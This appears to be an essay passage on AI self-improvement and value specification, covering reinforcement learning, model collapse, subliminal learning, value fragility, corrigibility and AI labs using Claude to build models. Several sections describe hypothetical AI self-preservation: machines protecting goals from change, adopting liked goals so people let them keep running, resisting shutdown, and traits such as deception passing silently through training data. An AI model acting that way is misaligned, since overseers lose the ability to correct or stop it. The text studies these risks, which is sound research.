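A model might also learn something new by combining skills it already has. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model has a 30% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises its chance on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities in roughly this way.

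The calculation assumes that a model can combine steps if it can do each one. Experimental results on this are mixed. Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required combining two of them. In most cases, their scores stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

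*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five small algebra problems, in which each answer was needed for the next. Models that had already seen solved chains of two problems learned to do the longer ones. Models that had seen only single problems did not improve, although they could solve each part. So reinforcement learning could extend an existing skill at combining problems, but didn't create that skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

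### How small a chance counts as an ability

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to lack an ability. In principle, a language model has at least a tiny chance of producing almost any string of text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution. On a keyboard with 30 keys, a random typist has about 1 chance in 10⁷⁴ of producing a particular 50-character answer. It would be silly to say the typist already had the ability and only needed to become more reliable.

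In Ashby's terms, raising a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 80% takes log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits of selection. Raising it from 1 in 10⁷⁴ to 80% takes about 245 bits. The first looks like choosing among things the model could already do, and the second like learning. But 256 failed attempts aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 97% of the time. The newly solvable problems that Chen, Zheng and colleagues found may therefore have been barely solvable before.

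People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model through reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and they conclude that "the knowledge was already there". Others would count the rise as evidence of new ability. The result is weak evidence for either view. They tested 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three more problems solved, and they compared an early stage of training with a late one, not with the model before training.

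In their other, more useful experiment, they planted mistakes in the model's working and tried to detect them from its internal activity. They could detect them about equally well at every stage of training, so the model's answers improved without the model representing these mistakes any more clearly.

By late 2026 the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability. The effect also depends on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it came straight after training on text, but mainly improved reliability when the model had already been trained on solutions to the same problems.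 I find the survey's conclusion plausible, though most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

### Models that set their own problems

Reinforcement learning of this kind uses up problems with known answers, which people have to write. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model makes up programming problems and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the results. The paper lists the model's training data as "No data". One of the systems it compares the model with used 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems.

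Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list of numbers, drops the smallest and adds up the rest. It chooses the input 4, 1, 7 and predicts the output without running the program. Python then runs the program and gets 11, so a prediction of 12 would fail without anyone needing to know the answer beforehand.

Python plays the same role here as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. People wrote the rules of the language, but those rules determine the results of countless programs that nobody has thought about. The model can therefore learn things its designers didn't know, but only about what programs do.

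"No data" applies only to the second stage of training. The system started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had already learned from text, including code. A model with random weights would hardly ever write a program that runs, so it would have almost nothing to practise on.

The designers also decided that programming was worth practising. Running code in Python can show that 12 is wrong, but not whether anyone needs a program that drops the smallest number. The scoring formula above doesn't help with this either, because it favours problems that the model solves only some of the time, and endless useless problems fit that description. A program that checks proofs could verify answers in mathematics as Python does in programming, and a laboratory could do so in chemistry. No such checker exists for whether an answer is kind, or whether it tells a worried patient what they need to know.

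### How copying loses what is rare

Training a model on its own output can also destroy what the base model had learned. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models got worse after training on text or images that models had generated. Researchers call this model collapse, and it can happen even to a model as simple as a bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples.

Suppose a program describes the heights of adults by a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 100 cm². In each round, the program draws 100 heights at random from its curve, then replaces the curve with one fitted to those 100 heights alone.

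The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own average. This tends to be slightly too small, because the average of a sample is always at least as close to the sample, by this measure, as the true average is. With 100 heights, the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 37,

so on average only about 37% of the variance is left, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. A few lucky runs pull that figure up, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

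The average height also drifts, typically by about 8 cm. If it stayed at 170 cm and the standard deviation fell to 6 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm would drop from about 1 in 44 to less than 1 in 2,000. Tall people are rare, so a sample may contain too few of them even though nothing in the process penalises them, and the next curve can't restore the ones that were missed. A language model could lose unusual words, minority opinions or rare methods of solving a problem in the same way.

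Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. If each round adds the new data to the original data, the damage stays limited. The heights show why. Suppose the first 100 heights are measurements of real people, and the program keeps them along with everything it generates later. In round *j* it fits the curve to 100*j* heights, and the expected variance falls by a fraction

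1 / (100j²)

The loss is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The losses shrink so quickly that their total stays below 2%, however many rounds there are.

This is a good reply to the claim that training on generated data must end in collapse. But keeping the original data preserves only the information it contains. If the original measurements include no children, keeping them gives the program no information about how tall children are.

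### A fondness for cats

Models can also pass on traits that nobody meant to include in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers. The data contained no mention of cats, but the student sometimes came to favour them, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

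Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning. They found it reliably in several of OpenAI's models and in an open Qwen model, and other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. Someone who read every list of numbers before training would have found nothing to remove.

The effect may depend on how developers train the student. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a method that reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers who train all the weights. This is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose the details of the training method it offers to customers.

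According to the argument from incomplete self-understanding, successors will lack what their designers left out. Through subliminal learning, they can also acquire traits their designers never chose to put in. A fondness for cats is harmless, but a student might pick up a tendency to deceive in the same way, and checking the format of the numbers it trained on would not detect this. Developers would have to think of testing the student's behaviour for deception.

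## Giving a machine goals we cannot fully state

Developers who worry that a model has picked up a tendency to deceive can test for it, because they know they value honesty. They can't test whether a model respects a value they hold without realising it, or can't put into words, because nobody would think to write the test.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought people normally cannot fully state their goals. In a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), he wrote that people like to believe they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. He called this self-deception, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous". He saw the greatest risk in programs designed to increase their own power.

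Intelligence Explosion's *Value is Complex and Fragile* illustrates the difficulty with a story about a device that makes any outcome you describe more likely. Your mother is inside a burning building, so you ask the device to get her out. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. After many corrections, you ask for her to be sitting beside you, unharmed, within ten minutes. Thirteen firemen rush in. One saves her, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries. You didn't want that, but you didn't think to add "without sacrificing twelve firemen" until you saw it happen. People can often recognise a bad outcome without being able to list them all in advance.

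### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single value could ruin everything else. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish to avoid repeating the same thing. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. People would consider this a terrible waste, but the mind would not be dissatisfied because it cannot get bored.

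Boredom might seem too useful for any intelligent machine to lack, because a machine that never tries anything new will never find anything better. Yudkowsky replies that this justifies only a limited amount of exploring. Suppose a machine chooses one activity a day, and a new activity is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10. It already knows one that scores 9.9. A new activity scores 5 on average, so trying one costs 4.9 points that day. There is a 1% chance that the new activity is better, and if so, it is better by 0.05 points on average. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 points for each later day, so trying something new is worthwhile only if the machine has at least

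4.9 / 0.0005 = 9,800

days left. With less than about 27 years to go, it should do the same thing every day. A person would enjoy the activity less each time, and so would go on looking for others.

The damage from one omission depends on how values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten good features. A future that scores 0 on one feature and 1 on the rest is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if its worth is their product. Yudkowsky thinks that some human values, though not all, work like the product. This is plausible for boredom, since endless repetition would spoil almost any other good thing. He gives examples but doesn't prove the general claim, which he says rests on about three-quarters of his earlier posts.

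Omissions from a goal do more harm when the machine pursuing it is powerful. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains that a machine pursuing a goal tends to push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then building machines that would try to cause as much of it as possible. Such a machine could score higher by making tiny smiling figures than by making people happy. The 70 kg of material in one adult would make 70,000 figures weighing a gram each, and the goal includes no reason to prefer the adult. The measure seems safe only because almost everything that looks happy in a human way in ordinary life is a person. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. Forbidding the figures wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine would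 turn to the next best way to raise the count, such as drugging people.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most convincing for a machine that can reshape the world around one goal. A weaker machine can't change the world as much, and people may notice what its goal leaves out while they can still correct it.

### A civilisation with nobody to enjoy it

A goal might also leave out consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a civilisation far richer and more advanced than ours in which nobody is conscious. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". He later told Coda Story that machines might one day run the whole park, but it would still need children to enjoy it.

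This could happen gradually. Suppose companies replace people with machines, and those machines with better ones, and judge each replacement by how much it produces. Consciousness will survive if the machines need it to work well. Otherwise it could disappear, as the sorting program's warning did, and no measure of output would reveal the loss. Natural selection acted only on how well our ancestors survived and reproduced, and it produced conscious animals, so consciousness may be closely tied to some useful ability. But a machine might have the same ability without consciousness, as an aeroplane flies without feathers. Yudkowsky describes a similar future, full of discoveries that nobody enjoys, though he isn't sure it is possible.

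Designers can't simply add consciousness to a list of requirements, because they have no agreed test for it. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

A machine without consciousness might also be worse at working out what people want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a machine that is far more intelligent than we are but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a colour scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She knows her subject better than anyone, but she has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, the machine might know everything about nerves without knowing what pain is like.

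### What ants would have asked for

Conitzer's main argument concerns things for which the designers have no concept at all. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and that the humans do this sincerely. The only question is what the ants should have told them to do. He tries several answers:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill predators | A fungus destroys many colonies. The humans have never studied disease, because that was not one of their tasks. |
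| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies, so that they can kill them. |
| Study anything, but only tell the ants what they learn | They can report where food is, but they can't explain infection to an ant. |
| Study anything, but act only in ways that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not make an antifungal drug. |
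| Anything that leaves ant hills as they are | They spread across the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth in the same hills. |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about what that is. It has some ants flown at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. |

An ant could find no mistake in the first instruction, since bridges and dead anteaters are good for ants. The ants left out medicine because they had no idea that it could exist, and they would not have thought of it however long they considered their own wishes. Conitzer worries that people would be in the same position with a machine as far above them as they are above ants.

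Unlike ants, people can learn new concepts when someone explains them, as the chess grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. Conitzer doubts that this goes far enough, because physicists have had quantum mechanics for a century and still have little intuitive understanding of it. But people can decide whether they want a computer without understanding the quantum mechanics of its chips. They only need to know how it will affect things they care about. So the comparison with ants is worrying mainly when an option's effects are as strange to us as its workings.

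### Why intelligence need not fill the gap

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all highly intelligent machines would protect their goals from change, so greater intelligence may not lead a machine to correct an incomplete goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) includes his example of a chess-playing robot that would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The Gödel machine's rule about its utility function, which the delivery robot used to reject a concern for flower beds, also protects the machine's goal from change.

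A machine that keeps making wrong predictions about biology will probably want to correct this, because good predictions help with almost any goal. It may not want to correct a flawed goal. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a machine that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When the machine examines this goal, it finds that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. By its own standard, it has no reason to change the goal, even though people would call it a flaw.

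This depends on the machine judging the future by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens if it doesn't. Suppose a chess program wins 50 of every 100 games and considers changing its goal to losing. It could then lose all 100. The change raises its score from 50 to 100 when judged by the new goal, but lowers it from 50 to 0 when judged by the present one. A program that used the new goal would make the change. It would escape its designers' goal, but only by adopting one that was easier to achieve, and it would be no closer to what they had left out of the original.

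A machine may sometimes change its goal because doing so helps it achieve the old one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider machines whose goals people or other machines can at least partly observe. Such a machine might make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to blackmail it. It might also adopt a goal that people like, so that they let it keep running. Once it had really changed its goal, it would not want to change back.

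The pressure to satisfy its inspectors could give a machine better values than its designers managed to specify, but the inspectors would have to recognise those values. Ants inspecting a human's goals, for example, would check for a hatred of anteaters but not for an interest in medicine.

Reflection could also remove something the designers had succeeded in putting in. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of curiosity. A machine might start out curious and later work out that curiosity is a rough guide to which information is worth having. If the machine didn't value curiosity for its own sake, it could replace curiosity with a calculation of what the information is worth.

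### Would a better reasoner have better goals?

People sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. Many people who once saw nothing wrong with slavery came to think it was wrong, and this looks more like a change in what they cared about than a better plan for getting what they already wanted. A capable machine might also change its goals in this way.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defended a version of this view in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that warnings about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outdid people at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think critically about goals. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, a machine intelligent enough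 to take over could also question a goal such as making paper clips.

Leonard Dung replied in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) that this misunderstands the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. A machine may reason very well about ethics and still not act on its conclusions. A good con artist knows what his victims would consider fair and uses that knowledge to cheat them. Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent machine could question its goals, but it would still need some reason to prefer different ones. People who turned against slavery already had sympathy and a sense of fairness to draw on. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, points out that even some humans would not become better by becoming smarter, since a cleverer and more disciplined serial killer would probably be more dangerous.

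The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a more detailed case for optimism in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016). He starts from the fact that programmers can't write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make as many paper clips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip has to be able to hold paper. The machine must therefore learn the details of its goal. But this seems impossible, because if the machine has a standard for revising its goal, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has none, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. He thinks people get round it by trying to make their aims and beliefs cohere, without treating any of them as beyond question.

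Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent machine plans for its later versions to share its goals. Because software can be copied and split, there is no sharp line between a later version of the machine and a separate descendant. The machine will also see that it is itself a descendant of its designers, who had goals for it, so it will try to make the useful paper clips they wanted. The designers are connected to other people in the same way, so the machine ends up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

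The argument is weakest where it moves from descendants to designers. A machine benefits when its successors share its goals, because they will then pursue those goals. It gains nothing similar by adopting its designers' goals, unless it already cares about them. Soares observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Coherence also doesn't rule out cruelty. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

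Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical. Six independent steps, each 82% likely, would have about the same chance of all holding (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). He also excludes any machine whose goal is simple enough to write out completely, because it would have nothing left to learn about that goal.

Some philosophers think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. Conitzer says that people who believe this may feel more comfortable about leaving decisions to a superintelligent machine, since it would be better than we are at discovering them. The machine would still have to act on those facts, and people might not like the result. He asks whether we would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

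Petersen's argument works better as advice to designers than as a prediction. Designers could try to build a machine that treats its goal as unfinished, because such a machine has a reason to look for what is missing.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed giving a machine the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The machine should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

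Having a machine act on what people would want if they knew more is sensible in simple cases. If a woman wants to drink from a glass without knowing it contains poison, a machine that cared about her should go by what she would want if she knew. This approach could also, in principle, supply values that nobody had thought of when the machine was built, just as ants would want medicine if they understood disease.

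But somebody still has to specify whose wishes count, what counts as an improvement to a person, and how much agreement is enough. The answers may change the result. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six, and who suspect they might never have had it otherwise. If one thought can change how a person turns out, improving people's knowledge in a different order might lead to different wishes. The machine would need a rule for choosing the order, and the designers would choose that rule according to their own unimproved wishes.

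Conitzer's ant council faces a worse problem, because an ant that understood space travel would be so unlike other ants that the council might learn nothing from its wishes about what ants want. The council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would rely on the humans' theory of what is good for ants.

### Learning values from examples

In value learning, a machine infers from evidence what people want. Soares considers training a machine to recognise good outcomes from labelled examples, much as programmers train one to recognise cats.

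The examples can have gaps too. If all the happy-looking things in the training data are happy people, a machine could learn equally well that people's happiness is good or that smiling figures are good. To rule out the second, someone would have to include a smiling figure labeled worthless, which is easy to forget because it seems too obvious. The machine could ask about the many things its examples don't settle. But Soares imagines it spending the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about height above sea level, so that its programmers have stopped listening by the time it asks whether the happy-looking things need brains.

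A machine may also outgrow the terms in which it learned its goal. Soares gives the example of a machine that wants to make diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later it develops a better theory of physics, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't find anything called a carbon atom in the new theory, it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The programmers would have to give it a way to work out that by carbon they meant atoms with six protons. That may be possible for carbon, but it would be harder for "person" or "freedom", because people already disagree about what those words cover.

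The programmers must therefore decide in advance what counts as evidence, how the evidence bears on values, and how to carry those values into a new picture of the world.

### What behaviour can't reveal

A machine could learn about values people can't state by watching what they do. But it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two.

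Let *R* be a person's preferences, written as a score for each outcome. Let *p* be their way of turning preferences into actions, and π their behaviour, so that

p(R) = π

Now imagine someone with exactly the opposite preferences, −R, and a way of choosing, *q*, that treats every preference as its opposite, so that q(R) = p(−R). Then

q(−R) = p(R) = π

Two people can want opposite things and still always behave in the same way. If a woman eats cake whenever she can, she may like cake and choose well, or she may hate cake and choose as badly as possible. She may also have no preferences and just be disposed to eat cake. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because all three explanations fit whatever she does.

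Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. An explanation that gives people the opposite preferences is only a couple of minus signs longer than the true one, and an explanation that gives them no preferences can be simpler than the true one. They conclude that the machine needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from observing their behaviour, such as that regret is usually a sign of a mistake.

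People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and a machine that learned from human text would probably pick up many of them. But the assumptions may be wrong where people misunderstand themselves. If a machine watched Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, it might wrongly conclude that they wanted stockings from the right-hand end of the table.

A machine that learns what people want might also change what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that the easiest way for a machine to satisfy human desires might be to rewire people's brains so that they desire only to lie on the ground. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify that people's present desires are what count, but people also want to be free to change their minds.

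### A machine that accepts correction

If a machine knows that it may be wrong about what people want, it has a reason to let them stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a household robot is thinking of tidying an old woman's desk. It believes there is a 70% chance that this would be worth 10 points to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10. Tidying without asking is worth 7 − 3 = 4 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks, and she stops it whenever tidying would do harm, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action to her,

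E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of the better choice without asking. So asking is never worse, provided that it costs nothing and she always judges correctly.

The benefit of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99.9% sure that tidying is worth 10 points, tidying without asking is worth 9.98 and asking is worth 9.99. If she mistakenly refuses useful help once in every hundred times, asking loses about 0.1 points and gains only 0.01, so the robot tidies the desk without asking.

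CIRL is a mathematical model in which a robot helps a person whose goal it doesn't know. Ryan Carey (2018) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot may be certain about the goal and still be wrong. If the programmers make a mistake in the set of goals the robot considers possible, or in how likely it thinks each one is at the start, the robot may have no reason to obey an order to shut down.

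### When the truth starts at zero

A robot that learns by Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the latest observation, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the old woman wants to do things for herself, but the programmers never thought of this. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that she wants peace and quiet and that she wants the housework done fast, and gives each a probability of 50%. It then offers to help ten times, and she refuses every time.

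| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of each refusal | Probability after ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants quiet | 50% | 40% | 99.9% |
| She wants speed | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| She wants to do things for herself | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The first hypothesis predicts each refusal twice as well as the second, so after ten refusals it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Its probability is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. The true hypothesis predicts the refusals best, but its probability started at zero, so no evidence can raise it. The robot decides to do all the housework while she is out.

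More evidence only raises the robot's confidence in the wrong answer. Even a tiny starting probability for the true hypothesis would have changed this. If it had started at one in a million, each refusal would have doubled its odds relative to the first hypothesis. The two would have been equally likely after about 19 refusals, and the true hypothesis would have reached about 99.9% after 29.

Designers could try to give every possible goal some probability. In theory, a machine could include every goal that a computer program can express, but no real machine could check them all. These goals would also include those of a woman who hates cake but always eats it.

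Carey wants a machine to obey an order to shut down as long as one small, carefully checked part of its software works, even if its whole theory of human values is wrong. Lenat's protected code served a similar purpose in EURISKO. Under Carey's approach, designers would still have to specify what counts as an order and who may give one.

They would also have to stop the machine from preventing the order. Soares imagines a learner that currently values smiling figures and can predict that further lessons will change what it values. Those lessons would lead to fewer smiling figures, so its current goal gives it a reason to remove the part of itself that learns. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had a complete proposal for avoiding this.

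### Adding hypotheses later

The robot could have noticed that something was wrong. If the woman just wanted quiet, she should have accepted help about six times in ten, and the chance of ten refusals in a row was only 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, but the robot could also check whether the best one explains the evidence well. Andreea Bobu and colleagues (2020) built this idea into robots that learn from people who correct them by pushing the robots' arms. When none of a robot's hypotheses explains a push well, the robot learns less from that push.

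A machine that detects that its set of hypotheses is bad still needs a better one. *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, by Rachel Ma and colleagues (2025), describes a method that lets the set grow while the machine works. As a person talks to the machine, a language model suggests, in ordinary words, goals the person might have, and the machine estimates how likely each one is, so the designers don't have to list the goals beforehand. The researchers tested the method on grocery shopping and on tasks in a simulated home, where it did better than a system that didn't keep track of goals. But the shoppers and residents were simulated too, so the experiment can't show whether the method would find a wish that the simulation left out.

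In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more cautious design called Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain what it observes, track how uncertain they are, and answer questions without acting in the world. Conitzer compares such machines to the humans who were allowed only to talk to the ants. Those humans learned what was killing the colonies but couldn't explain it to the ants.

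A language model could easily suggest that an old woman wants to do things for herself, because people have often written about this, but it is less likely to suggest a wish that nobody has put into words. The robot's best chance of discovering such a wish would be to notice that she kept refusing its help and that none of its explanations accounted for her refusals.

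## AI companies using models to build the next models

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their language models for much of the work of building the next ones. This is the closest thing to recursive self-improvement that exists, although people still choose the aims and decide what to release. Most of the figures on this work come from the companies, which have records nobody else can see but also sell the models. Few outsiders have been able to check what the companies report.

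### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than their value.

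In September the company published a broader index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. It rates tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, called "leads", up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

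The word "leads" overstates the model's role at AL4, where a person gives it a high-level instruction and supervises while it does most of the task. At AL5 the model would also identify the problem and put the solution into use, and Anthropic has found none of its own work at that level. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't recalculate it. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to bring in outside evaluators with about as much access as its own risk staff.

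OpenAI made a similar announcement that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), claiming to have built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that by mid-August its research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices. But both figures measure how much the agents and models were used, so a day spent on a dead end can add as much to them as a day that leads to a discovery.

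### Choosing what to work on

People still choose almost all the goals. OpenAI reports that its staff set research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals.

Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgment, choosing the next step in an investigation already under way. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone off course, for example while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. Claude models were given the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time.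 Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher chose well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's choices were good and half bad, a model that won 64% of the time against the bad choices and 20% against the good ones would win about 42% of the time overall, so following it everywhere would make the research worse. Even a model that always won would have shown only that it could continue an investigation, because someone else had decided that the crashing run was worth investigating.

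Anthropic argues that AI could advance quickly even if Claude never learned to choose goals well, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic may well be right about the speed, but each person would then direct far more work without understanding any better what they wanted, and anything they forgot would be missing from more of the result.

### Data from outside the company

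Models help AI companies write code and prepare training tasks, but much of the training material still comes from people outside those companies. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describes an industry that supplies it. Mercor packages records of how businesses do their work, and Scale AI has experts build realistic practice tasks that a computer can mark. In February 2026, Scale AI reported that nearly half of its new training projects involved such practice environments.

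This data matters to the argument from incomplete self-understanding because it gives a successor information about people other than its designers. A lawyer who writes practice tasks may supply knowledge that no engineer at the AI company has. But she also has to write the marking scheme, which can reward only the parts of her judgment that she can state. If she would refuse to sign a contract because something about it bothers her, but she can't say what, the scheme can't reward a model for noticing the same thing. She could mark every attempt herself, but automatic marking is meant to make that unnecessary.

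Developers also train models on public code, and models now write more and more of it. People add some human judgment by testing and reviewing this code and deciding what to keep. Reviewers could still miss a trait that passes from one model to the next through the code, as a liking for a particular animal passed through lists of numbers.

### A research problem handed to agents

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day be in the weaker model's position. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran their own experiments, and shared findings with one another.

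The floor in this test is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it closes:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' result would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

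The agents also worked many more hours, 800 in total compared with perhaps 80 for two people working for a week. But their computing power cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so the extra time was not very expensive.

Anthropic cautions that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents had a strong incentive to find methods that worked on the models used for scoring, but the score did not measure whether those methods would work on others.

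The scoring rules also defined what counts as a failure of supervision. The people who wrote them could measure failure because they had the correct answers, which supervisors of a machine much smarter than themselves won't have.

### Running experiments

Models do best when the goal is fixed. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training has not become 52 times faster.

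The argument from incomplete self-understanding predicts no obstacle here, because a clock and the checks can recognise faster code.

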